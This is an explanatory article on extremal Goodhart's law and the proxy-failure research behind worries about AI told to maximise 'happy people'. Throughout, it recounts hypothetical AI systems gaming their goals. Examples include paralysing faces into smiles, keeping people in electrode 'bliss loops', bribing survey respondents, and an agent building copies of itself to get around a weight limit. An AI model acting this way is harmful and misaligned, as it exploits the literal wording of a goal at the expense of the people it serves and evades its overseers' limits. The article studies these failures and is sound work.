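# Extremal Goodhart and the goal of "happy people": why maximising a vague welfare term can give results nobody wanted

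## What is extremal Goodhart?

Extremal Goodhart is a way a measure can fail when something pushes it to a very high value. In ordinary conditions, the measure rises and falls with the thing people care about. But values that high occur only in unusual conditions, where that relationship no longer holds. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the term for a worry about loosely worded goals, such as "make as many happy people as possible".

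A person who gives that instruction probably pictures people like the ones they know on a good day, in decent health, with friends and something to do, and glad to be alive. The instruction leaves out most of these details. Used as a rule for scoring outcomes, it gives a higher score to a world that contains more things that count as people and as happy. Friendship, variety, freedom and the fate of the people already alive affect the score only where they raise that number.

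This hardly matters at the scale people normally act on. A government that tried to increase the number of happy people would treat illness and relieve poverty, and the person who gave the instruction would recognise the result as what they meant. Problems arise when a system searches far beyond the options governments consider and picks whichever scores highest.

### The basic terms

An example from the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, illustrates the general problem. A university promotes researchers by how many papers they publish. Its *true goal*, meaning what the people setting the task want, whether or not anyone can state it, is good research. The paper count is the *proxy*, the measurable or written stand-in that a person or system tries to raise.

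An *optimiser* is any process that searches among options for ones that score higher. Examples include a promotions committee, a researcher deciding what to write next, and a computer program comparing bridge designs. A *maximiser* is an optimiser that takes the highest-scoring option it can find. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, describes most optimisation as using a function to score a space of options and choosing one with a high score. A *utility function* is a scoring function that covers every possible outcome and whose value a maximiser tries to make as large as possible. A shopper who always buys the cheapest washing machine, whatever its other qualities, behaves as if utility were the money left over.

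*Optimisation pressure* is how hard and how widely someone searches for a high score. A committee that compares fifty thousand applicants applies far more of it than one that compares five, and will come across much stranger applicants. In the university's case, the pressure also affects researchers, who may start to publish flawed work in journals with low standards or split one paper into three. With enough pressure, the university reaches a *degenerate outcome*, which is a score at or near the maximum without the thing that people wanted the score to measure. For example, a department could have ten thousand papers and no findings.

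### Goodhart's law

The name comes from Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England. In a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, he wrote that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists this paper as the first reference to Goodhart's law.

He was thinking of a stable relation that he and his colleagues had found around 1970 between the amount of money in the British economy, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct controls on lending. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, grew far faster than the relation allowed, while the relation for a narrower measure held up. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that such relations became unreliable in most developed countries at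 the time, and that the relation for the central bank's own chosen indicator almost always broke down most clearly. He describes the law as a "jocular footnote" to that observation.

People outside economics usually hear a shorter version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) credits this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who drew on Keith Hoskin.

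### Four ways for a proxy to break

Neither wording gives a mechanism. Garrabrant (2017) argued in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that there are at least four, and illustrated each with height as a proxy for basketball skill.

*Regressional Goodhart* is the mildest form. Suppose the proxy equals the true goal plus some noise. Selecting for a high proxy value also selects for high noise, so the winner is good but not as good as it looks. For example, tall people tend to be better at basketball, and height itself helps, but the best player at the time of Garrabrant's post was 6′3″ (1.91 m), and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not have been as good.

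*Causal Goodhart* arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. In Garrabrant's example, someone who wants to be taller notices that skilled basketball players are tall and starts practising basketball. This failure doesn't occur when one only selects among existing cases, because choosing a skilled player does help to find a tall person.

*Adversarial Goodhart* needs a second party with goals of its own. If teams select for height, hopeful players have a reason to lie about their height. Garrabrant considers this the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, and it fits the British episode reasonably well. Goodhart thought a large part of the explanation was that the new policy encouraged banks to compete for deposits, which inflated the quantity the Bank was watching.

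The example for the remaining type, *extremal Goodhart*, is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″ (2.72 m). If the ordinary relation between height and basketball skill had held, he would have been a phenomenal player. But he grew that tall because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. His height was honestly reported and accurately measured, but the relation between height and skill comes from people who grew tall in the usual way, and nobody reaches 2.72 m that way.

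This is hard to see in records of ordinary cases. Very few people are nearly as tall as Wadlow, so adding him to a table of several thousand players would hardly change the correlation between height and skill. Even when a correlation is strong, real and carefully measured, the highest value of the proxy can go with a very low value of the goal.

### Two routes to the extreme

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides extremal Goodhart into two types. It uses *G* for the true goal and *M* for the proxy, which it calls the metric.

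One route to extremal Goodhart is *model insufficiency*. Somebody learns a simplified relation between metric and goal from a limited range of cases, where it is accurate enough. Selecting for high values of the metric then favours cases where the neglected part of the relation is large. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as *M* = *G* + *G′*, where the extra term *G′* depends on the state of the world. In their example, somebody approximates a curve with a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small wherever there are data.

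An illustration with invented numbers shows how bad this can get. Suppose that a person's wellbeing depends on *h*, the hours of company they have in a week, as

*G* = 5 + 0.2*h* − 0.002*h*²

and that researchers have only studied people with between 0 and 10 hours. In that range the squared term never exceeds 0.2 of a point, which would vanish in the noise of any survey, so the researchers adopt the straight line *M* = 5 + 0.2*h*. An optimiser with modest powers that raises people from 5 hours to 10 does them good. A maximiser goes to 112 hours, which is every waking hour of the week. The line predicts a wellbeing of 27.4. The true figure is 2.3, well below the 5 of a person with no company at all. The best point was at 50 hours, and nothing in the straight line marks it.

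The other route is a *change in regime*. Here the learned relation may be exactly right for all the cases anyone has observed, and a different relation holds beyond some threshold *a*:

*G* = *M* + *x* when *M* ≤ *a*, and *G* = *M* + *y* when *M* > *a*.

Manheim and Garrabrant use wind as an example. An instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for, so the relationship between measured speed and damage changes above that speed. Or the process itself may differ, as when wind speed rises with height in one pattern near the ground and another above the atmospheric boundary layer.

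In another invented example, this time about welfare, a health service asks everybody to rate each day from 0 to 10, and yearly averages up to 9.5 match how well people's lives are going. No ordinary life produces a 10 every evening for a year, but a drug might if it abolished distress along with most other feeling and left people answering "10" out of habit. If *a* is 9.5, *x* is 0 and *y* is −8, a population averaging 9.5 has a true welfare of 9.5, while one averaging 10 has a true welfare of 2. (The same could happen with smiling faces as a sign of happiness.) The formula is only a sketch, and with a constant *y* a high enough score would make up for the drop. Here that would take an average above 17.5, which is impossible on a scale that stops at 10.

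The two routes call for different remedies. Under model insufficiency, the true curve is the same inside and outside the observed range, so a large and precise enough study of people with 0 to 10 hours of company could in principle detect the bend. No such study could detect a change in regime, because even perfect knowledge of every score below 9.5 would reveal nothing about the drug.

### Telling extremal from regressional

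In both variants, somebody picks the option with the top score and is disappointed, so the two can look the same. They differ in whether picking that option was a mistake.

Garrabrant points out that with regressional Goodhart alone, the option with the largest proxy value is still the best choice. Suppose that true values and measurement noise both follow bell curves around zero with the same spread. An option that scores 4 then has an expected true value of 2, and an option that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5. The option that scores 4 is the better choice, even though its true value will probably be lower than its score. Under extremal Goodhart, it may be worse than the option that scores 3, or worse than an option picked at random. More search keeps helping in the regressional case, although the proxy becomes less accurate, while in the extremal case it helps up to a point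 and then does harm. Garrabrant also finds this second pattern in a simple model of a bell curve with its edges cut off.

Garrabrant states the regressional rule without conditions, but it needs one. Demski and Garrabrant mention a proxy that equals the true value plus or minus 10, with equal probability, where true values are rarely more than 3 from zero. A score of 11 then almost certainly means a true value of 1, and a score of −7 a true value of 3, so the option with the lower score is almost certainly better. The rule holds for bell-shaped noise but fails for lumpy noise like this. Anyone who knows how the noise is distributed can still correct for it and choose by the corrected score.

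Correcting for the extremal variant is harder because it requires knowledge of cases that nobody has observed. Demski and Garrabrant liken the difference between the two variants to the difference between interpolation (estimating between known points) and extrapolation (estimating beyond them). In principle, a system could have well-founded probabilities about unobserved cases and allow for the risk. But they doubt that those probabilities could be trusted to judge proposals that a powerful search had selected for looking good by the same probabilities. They doubt human judgement just as much under those conditions.

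Trials at low optimisation pressure are therefore weak evidence of how a measure will behave at high pressure. Demski and Garrabrant expect the variants to appear in roughly this order as pressure rises: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. Someone who tests a "happy people" score on small decisions will find it a slightly noisy but useful guide whether or not it fails at the extreme.

### Objections to the taxonomy

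Not everyone finds the four categories well drawn. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, complains that "adversarial" is far broader than the others and lumps together quite different ways of giving an agent bad incentives. It also objects that statistics define some of the categories while the presence of agents defines another, which makes it hard to show that they don't overlap or that they cover everything. (The writer had largely made peace with this last point, on the ground that nobody was likely to do better.)

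One objection is that regressional Goodhart isn't a case of Goodhart's law. If taller players are better on average across the whole range of heights, then height is as imperfect a measure after selection as it was before, and the relation hasn't collapsed. This objection seems right, at least for the law as Goodhart worded it, but it doesn't apply to extremal Goodhart, where the relation does collapse under pressure.

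David Manheim replied in the comments that he and Garrabrant had already acknowledged in their paper that the adversarial category was less clear than the rest. He added that his later work treats every failure involving several agents as a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, "adversarial" describes who causes the failure, while the other labels describe what goes wrong. A hostile party can therefore cause an extremal failure. Garrabrant expects this because a few worlds with extreme proxy values are easier to manipulate than all worlds at once.

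Extremal and causal Goodhart can also be hard to tell apart, including in cases close to "happy people". Demski and Garrabrant consider a system whose task is to satisfy human preferences, and a drug that makes people care about nothing except the drug. Giving people the drug would make the task much easier. This can be called extremal, since typical actions leave people's preferences alone and the very highest scores come from actions that tamper with them. But tampering also breaks the link between satisfied preferences and a good life, so the case could equally be called causal. Demski and Garrabrant leave open whether it fits one of the four types of Goodhart or needs a fifth.

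## Why does the highest-scoring outcome tend to be an odd one?

Robert Wadlow was one very unusual man, so his case can't show that proxies generally tend to fail at their highest values. A system that maximises a happiness score is worrying only if they do, and for reasons that don't depend on a rare disease.

### A correlation that runs out of room

*Goodhart Taxonomy* contains a small model in which the failure occurs without any disease or mistake in the data. The proxy *M* and the goal *G* are correlated and each follows a bell curve, but only points inside a certain circle are possible. Garrabrant gives no numbers, so as an illustration, suppose *M* and *G* each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the circle's radius is 5.

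Well inside the circle, the most likely value of *G* is 0.8 times *M*, so options that score 2 tend to be worth about 1.6, and options that score 3 about 2.4. The line *G* = 0.8*M* meets the circle at roughly *M* = 3.9, *G* = 3.1. At higher values of *M*, no option has the *G* that the correlation predicts. At *M* = 4.5, the predicted *G* is 3.6, but the highest possible is 2.2. At *M* = 5, the only possible option has a *G* of 0.

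The average value of *G* starts to fall slightly before the likeliest value does, because the circle cuts off the best options at each score. The average peaks at about 2.7, when *M* is about 3.65. Only about one random option in 14,000 scores above 3.65, and fewer than one in 100 million score above 4.5. Someone who tested the proxy on a few thousand options would probably see only improvement.

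A better proxy doesn't change the end result. With a correlation of 0.99, the line meets the circle at about (3.55, 3.52), so the optimiser finds better options on the way, but the point with the highest *M* is still (5, 0). This is because the circular boundary allows an option to be extreme in *M* only if its *G* is unremarkable. If the possible points filled a square instead, with *M* and *G* each free to go up to 5, the options with the highest *M* would have an average *G* of nearly 4. With no boundary, *G* would keep rising with *M* without limit. Garrabrant notes that extremal Goodhart disappears for plain correlated bell curves.

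Zero is the average of *G*, so complete optimisation leaves people as well off as they would be, on average, if an option were picked at random. They lose a benefit they could have had, but nothing terrible happens, and an argument that optimisation leads to catastrophe would need assumptions beyond this model.

### Competition for the same resources

One way to add harm is to let the proxy omit something that uses the same resources as the things it counts. Suppose a planner has a budget of 100. The planner spends *a* on things that raise a happiness score and *b* on something the score leaves out, say people's freedom to run their own lives. True value is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra unit of either does less good than the one before. (These numbers are invented too.)

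The planner starts with *a* = 10, *b* = 40 and half the budget unspent. True value is 9.5. An optimiser scored only on *a* first puts the unspent half into *a*, which gives (60, 40) and raises true value to 14.1. This is almost as good as the best possible split, (50, 50). But the score can still go up if the optimiser moves money from *b* to *a*. At (100, 0), the score is at its maximum and true value has dropped to 10.

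Even this is slightly better than the starting point. When true value is a sum of square roots, removing *b* lowers it by only a limited amount, and a large *a* can make up for the loss. If true value is ln *a* + ln *b* instead, the optimiser takes the same path but the result is much worse. True value rises from 6.0 at the start to 7.8 at (60, 40), falls below its starting level once *b* is under about 4.2, and reaches 0 when *b* is 0.01. Each further halving of *b* reduces it by another 0.7, without limit. The logarithm suits essential goods such as food, where no amount of anything else makes up for having none.

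The same difference determines how much a nearly complete proxy is worth. If ten goods share the budget and value is again the sum of their square roots, an even split gives 31.6. An optimiser whose proxy counts only nine of the goods spends nothing on the tenth and ends at 30, a loss of 5 per cent. With logarithms, the total falls without limit as the tenth good approaches zero, even though the proxy counts the other nine. The claim that small omissions ruin everything therefore depends on the omitted good being indispensable, which people may believe of freedom but doubt of variety in music.

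If the two goods are interchangeable, so that true value is *a* + *b*, the harm disappears because (100, 0) is as good as any other way of spending the money. It also disappears if *b* doesn't draw on the budget, or if spending on *a* produces *b* as well.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this kind of example into a general result. In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and people always prefer more of each. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so raising any attribute leaves less room to raise the others. An AI system, which they call a robot, is given a proxy to maximise. The proxy's formula is fixed, depends on only some of the attributes, and rises with each of those. The robot then increases the proxy's value step by step, as far as it can.

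Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy must be at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could get a higher score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly to make it possible to raise one in the proxy, so the world would not have settled.

A minimum need not be terrible, as the square-root example shows. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is. Name any level of utility, however low. The robot is certain to push people down to that level or below it, whichever incomplete proxy they chose, if two things hold:

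- The possible states that are at least as good as any given level form what mathematicians call a compact set, which here means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough, so that things become sufficiently bad before it reaches its floor.

The logarithmic budget satisfies both conditions if one measures each good by its logarithm, which can fall without limit. The square-root budget fails the second, because spending can't go below zero and zero isn't that bad. Interchangeable goods fail the first. The converse of the theorem also holds: where compactness fails, there is some incomplete proxy that a robot can optimise fully while utility keeps returning to a decent level. The guarantee holds however the robot searches, so even the least harmful route would end in the same place.

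Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. They can measure revenue easily and engagement quality with some effort, so they put only these two in the proxy. Overall utility is the sum of all four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. In the simulation, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. It eventually drops below its starting value whichever two attributes the designers put in the proxy.

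The second condition also matters a lot in this example. The best possible state has 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. If the proxy weights revenue and quality equally and no attribute can go below zero, the robot finishes with about 7.1 each of revenue and quality and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. This result is poor, but the loss is bounded. For an unbounded loss, wellbeing would have to be able to fall far below zero.

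Referees for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper in 2020, noticed this. In NeurIPS's *Review 1* (2020), a referee summarises the theorem roughly as saying that if some possible states are bad without limit, a perfect optimiser will do badly without limit. The theorem does assume that a catastrophe is available, but the summary is a little unfair because the theorem also proves that an incomplete proxy leads there, which is not obvious. The overall assessment, NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020), was mostly favourable but raised concerns about whether the result applied to current real-world settings and how opaque its conditions were.

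### Changing the proxy along the way

The theorem assumes that nobody revises the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off.

This isn't enough by itself. Before the person can react, the robot might destroy a great deal of some omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the score. The person can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching the robot off immediately, which also prevents any gain. They can do better with an "efficient" robot, which gives up omitted attributes only to get more of the included ones. The person can then build the proxy from the attributes where an extra unit of the shared resource currently adds most to utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for small enough changes, a higher score on this proxy means higher true utility. After the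 world has changed, the person chooses a new proxy.

In the budget example, the person would name *a* while it is the scarcer good and switch to *b* as soon as *a* overtakes *b*. If the switches are frequent enough, spending stays close to an even split and never gets near (100, 0). In the general model, the guarantee lasts until the best of the omitted attributes matters as much as the included ones. If the robot can also hold everything outside the proxy constant, the person can do better by naming the most and least valuable attributes each time. The process then converges on the best possible state.

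A government that revises its index of wellbeing every few years does something similar. But the proof relies on demanding assumptions. The person must be able to see the attributes that the proxy omits and judge how much each one matters. The robot must change the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and it must not interfere with the revisions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that holding a large and partly unknown set of attributes constant is also a hard problem.

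### Edge instantiation

The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already made the basic point informally. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky reports Russell's point that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to set all the unconstrained aspects to extreme values. For instance, maximising human safety would drive human freedom to zero.

A variable that isn't in the score can still go to an extreme, because it usually affects the score indirectly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, uses the example of a system that tries to produce as many smiling faces as possible. The size of a face isn't part of the score, but smaller faces leave room for more of them, so the system makes them as small as it can. Maximising the score wouldn't push a variable to an extreme if that variable had no effect on the score, direct or indirect. There are many such variables in a search confined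 to a few options, but probably few in one that covers everything a very capable system could do with the matter and energy around it.

Yudkowsky calls the general problem *edge instantiation*. He claims that, for most utility functions people might write down or teach, the highest-scoring outcome lies at an edge of the possible outcomes that looks weird to people, or isn't what they meant at all. He distinguishes this from mere ambiguity. A system that picked at random from the many things "smiling face" covers might surprise people now and then, but a maximiser surprises them systematically because ordinary examples almost never score highest.

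He also claims that simple patches don't fix the problem. He imagines an owner who tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron and gives it a utility function that assigns a higher value to more water. The agent floods the building. The owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, and it uses its 50 kilograms to build other agents, which flood the building. The owner then rewrites the goal to give full marks for four buckets and nothing extra for more. Now the agent may keep refilling the cauldron with the help of copies of itself, because this raises the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. Even with a ceiling on the score, the agent still has a reason to take extreme measures if they make reaching the ceiling slightly more certain.

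Yudkowsky calls this a hypothesis and says it assumes that a system doesn't automatically care about what its makers meant, and that human values are complicated. If those values were very simple, people could write them out in full, and the highest-scoring outcome would be exactly what people wanted.

A good outcome can also lie at an edge of what is possible. In the budget example, the best split, (50, 50), does so because it uses the whole budget. Any goal that rises with every resource is best met at some boundary, including the goals people really have. Problems arise at the corners, where something people care about is at its minimum. Diminishing returns keep the true optimum away from the corners, but nothing does this for a proxy that ignores *b*. Yudkowsky supports his claim about "most utility functions" with examples and with the failure of several patches. A proof exists only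 under conditions like those of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell.

### Goodhart's curse

Another of Yudkowsky's ideas starts from errors rather than omissions. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains technical ideas, combines Goodhart's law with the optimiser's curse, a result from decision analysis. The optimiser's curse is regressional Goodhart in estimates of value. The option with the highest estimate is probably worth less than its estimate, and the expected gap grows with the number of options searched.

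In the article's example, five actions are each worth $10, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are each worth −$20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate among the good actions will be around $12. About nine times in ten, at least one bad action will have a higher estimate than that, so a search for the highest estimate will usually pick one of the actions with the least accurate estimates.

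Yudkowsky claims that the same thing happens to errors in the definition of a goal, and calls this *Goodhart's curse*. A powerful system that maximises a proxy will, in effect, seek out the outcomes where the proxy most exceeds the true goal. This can happen even if the system isn't hostile and doesn't want to find loopholes, because very high scores are more likely among those outcomes.

A statistician would suggest lowering high estimates according to how uncertain they are. Arbital accepts that this works if the correction is right, but objects, much as Demski and Garrabrant do, that a wide enough search would find the correction's flaws. The article also says that nobody had yet set out the exact conditions for the curse convincingly. It cites Garrabrant's unbounded bell curves as a case where taking the highest score is still the best policy, although the optimiser's curse is fully present.

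### The shape of the error

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) explains why bell curves are harmless and which distributions would not be. It treats the proxy as the goal plus an error, and at first assumes the two are independent. What happens to the goal as the proxy score rises then depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare.

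Suppose the goal runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally common. To score 10, an excellent option, worth 1, needs an error of 9, while a worthless option, worth 0, needs an error of 10. A score of 10 therefore favours the excellent option only as much as an error of 9 is more likely than an error of 10. The table shows how much more likely it is under three invented error distributions.

| Shape of the error | Odds in favour of the excellent option at a score of 10 | Odds at a score of 100 | Average goal as scores go on rising |
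|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 13,000 to 1 | about 10⁴³ to 1 | rises towards 1 |
| Exponential, average 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | stalls at 0.58 |
| Power law, exponent 3.5 | 1.4 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 | falls back to 0.5 |

If errors follow a bell curve, an error of 10 is so much rarer than one of 9 that a very high score is strong evidence of a good option. If they follow an exponential distribution, each extra unit of size makes an error rarer by the same factor, so beyond a certain score more selection neither helps nor hurts. If they follow a power law, huge errors are only slightly rarer than errors a little smaller, so an enormous score gives almost no information about how well the option meets the goal.

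If power-law errors are small to begin with, the average goal first rises well above 0.5 and then falls steeply. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this strong Goodhart, because the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top options. They estimate that even with an overall correlation of 0.99, it can be unsafe to select fewer than the top 14 per cent, and that taking the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

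If the goal has a thicker tail than the error, so that extremely good options are more common than extremely large errors, the proxy becomes an excellent guide at the extreme. If the error has the thicker tail, serious harm can still require very strong selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations, the harm became strong only when selection reached about one option in four million.

When the error is independent of the goal and the goal lies between 0 and 1, the worst result is a return to the average, as in the circle. To get a disaster, El-Mhamdi and Hoang have to let the error depend on the goal. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is thicker where the goal is worse. The highest scores then come increasingly from terrible options, and their average goal value falls without limit.

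Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study such dependence further and use slightly different names for the cases. Goodhart's law is *benign* when the correlation between proxy and goal fades among the top scores but the goal still rises to its maximum. It is *weak* when the goal stays below some level lower than its maximum, and *strong* when the goal falls to its minimum. By these definitions, the goal's return to its average under a power law counts as weak.

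They find that bell curves stay benign even if the error and the goal are correlated, provided that the goal varies more than the error. (This condition excludes proxies that were negatively correlated with the goal from the start, which nobody would have chosen.) They also construct an example in which the goal has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and worse options tend to have larger errors. If the errors are at least 1 and follow a power law with an exponent of 3, options that score above 100 have an average goal value of roughly 1/10,000. With an exponent of 4, which makes large errors rarer, it is roughly 1/1,000,000. Thinner tails therefore lead to worse outcomes at such high scores in this example, the reverse of what one would expect if error and goal were independent, so the relation between the two can matter more than the thickness of the tail.

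El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that thick tails arise when a system changes the people it serves. They simulated a recommender whose users gradually come to like whatever they have been shown. The designers' measure underestimates this effect but still has a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. Among 100,000 candidate algorithms, the highest true satisfaction was 56,539, but the algorithm with the highest measured score achieved only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang add that such a simple example isn't compelling evidence about what happens in practice. Experiments with learned reward models provide a more direct test.

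### Is the bad case the normal one?

None of these results shows how common the harmful conditions are. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. A proxy leaves many dimensions of human preferences unconstrained, and the error can grow along any of them, so they think it unlikely that the error's tail is thinner than the goal's. They acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific distributions and that nobody can measure the tail in advance, since that would require a formula for the true goal. This seems a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the tail is thick. For a result to be much worse than average, the largest errors must also coincide with the worst outcomes. For "happy people", one has to argue for that by considering which outcomes would score highly under that wording.

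Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to show that catastrophe is the normal result. Their argument doesn't require an attribute that can fall without limit. They define a catastrophe as any result below a chosen threshold between two baselines. One is an untrained system that acts at random, which achieves nothing useful but does little damage, like a robot that falls over and lies there. The other is a supremely capable system with an arbitrary goal, which rearranges the world into something people would almost certainly hate. They then prove that a proxy which keeps a fully capable system above the threshold must contain a minimum amount of information about what people want. This minimum is large if acceptable outcomes are rare, and proportionally larger if any given outcome is unlikely to be attainable, because the proxy must then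 rank many fallbacks correctly.

If the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal yields about 0.001, and any particular outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, these invented figures give a size of about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is a small file. Concluding that no practical proxy is safe would require far smaller probabilities. Marklund and colleagues argue for them using the example of a software agent whose outcomes are complete histories of everything it will observe. A single history might take terabytes to describe, and a safe proxy might need millions or billions of fallbacks.

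The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so a system that learned that one world of healthy, free people is good would learn nothing about an almost identical world. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value. But their argument that grouping hardly helps assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, which is doubtful for broad groups. A very capable system could almost always reach some world of healthy, free people, even if each particular one were almost always out of reach, and much less information would then be needed.

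The paper also contains a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. For any limit on how much information a proxy can carry, some proxy within that limit does better than the harmless baseline when optimised with the right moderate pressure, as long as some harmless policies are better than others. Limited optimisers are designed in the hope of achieving this improvement, but the theorem doesn't identify the right pressure in any given case.

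## What would a maximiser do with the word "happy"?

The outcomes that get the highest happiness score depend on what the score measures. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants an AI system to promote happiness. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so the programmer must define it. A paraphrase such as "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature" replaces one undefined phrase with another. Many current systems learn terms from examples instead, but somebody still has to decide what the examples show.

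A measure of happiness could track outward signs, such as smiles or survey answers, or it could try to capture happiness itself, which people have variously taken to be pleasure, satisfaction with one's life, getting what one wants, or a flourishing life. All of these are decent guides under ordinary conditions, but each can easily be pushed to an extreme score.

### Smiling faces

People mostly smile when something pleases them, and few can keep up a false smile all day. So the polling company Gallup asks people around the world whether they smiled or laughed a lot the day before. In its *What Is the World's Emotional Temperature?* (2025), the share who said yes ranges from 36 per cent in Türkiye to 92 per cent in Indonesia.

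In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed using signs like these to give AI its values. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then use what these machines had learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. Hibbard hoped the more intelligent machines would feel unconditional love for all humans.

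Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard's AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, so no molecular picture could fool it.

Yudkowsky answers in *Magical Categories* with an argument about learning from examples. Suppose people label some smiles as positive examples and some frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative. A rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits every label, and so does a rule that excludes them. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and the number of ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to that number. Each label only halves the number of rules that still fit. The labels therefore don't determine which rule the machine adopts. That depends on how it generalises, and a machine that had seen many real faces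 might still generalise as Hibbard expected.

Yudkowsky then supposes that Hibbard's machine can recognise human smiles perfectly, and argues that this wouldn't help. A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful enough one can wire people's faces into permanent smiles and mass-produce copies. This is the stronger objection because it doesn't depend on the machine misidentifying smiles.

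Bostrom has a similar example, which John Danaher recounts in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. An AI system with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a constant grin. If the programmers forbid direct interference with those muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. The smiles would no longer be a sign of happiness, and the people could be terrified. Bostrom calls this *perverse instantiation*, meaning that a system achieves a goal as worded, but in a way its makers would find perverse. Danaher explains that people overlook such options because of biases and filters that an AI system may lack. Whether a system this clever would also understand what people meant, and act on it, is a separate question.

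### Answers to a survey

Surveys avoid the need to read people's faces. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) ranks countries for the World Happiness Report by the *Cantril ladder*, a question that asks respondents to rate their present life from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best.

The answers fit what people know from other sources about good lives. Income, healthy life expectancy, having someone to count on, freedom, generosity and perceived corruption together explain more than three-quarters of the variation across countries and years. But Helliwell and colleagues base their ranking on respondents' own judgements rather than on these six factors, because any index of the factors would reflect the researchers' views about what to include.

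A maximiser of the average answer would have easier options than improving the six factors. Gallup typically interviews about 1,000 people a year in each country, so the maximiser would only need to bribe, coach or threaten about 147,000 people across the 147 countries in the ranking, and everyone else's life could stay the same or get worse.

Even if somebody protected the survey against this, a maximiser could exploit the wording of the question, which asks people to rate their lives against the best life they think possible. People who had never heard of a better life than their own might honestly answer 10, even though their lives had not improved.

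### Pleasure

Pleasure is harder to fake than a smile or an answer. Food, rest, company and success usually bring it, while injury and loss bring pain, so pleasure is a rough guide to how well a life is going. But it is possible to produce the feeling without the usual causes. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in a reward area of rats' brains, and the rats kept pressing a lever that delivered a small shock there.

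Several well-known AI examples work the same way. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wrote in the *New Yorker* article *Moral Machines* (2012) that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. A literal drip would fail, since dopamine in the bloodstream hardly enters the brain, and many neuroscientists connect dopamine more closely with wanting things than with enjoying them. In Bostrom's version, an AI with the goal "make us happy" uses electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres to keep people in a permanent "bliss loop".

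*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) gives the fullest treatment. It describes a *Golem Genie*, named after a creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as told, with unintended results. The genie tells you it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you fail, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone puts to it.

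Muehlhauser and Helm expect any existing moral theory to turn out badly because the genie has *superpower*, meaning it can use highly efficient methods that nobody expected, and *literalness*, meaning it follows precise rules without common sense. If you choose hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that one ought to maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible.

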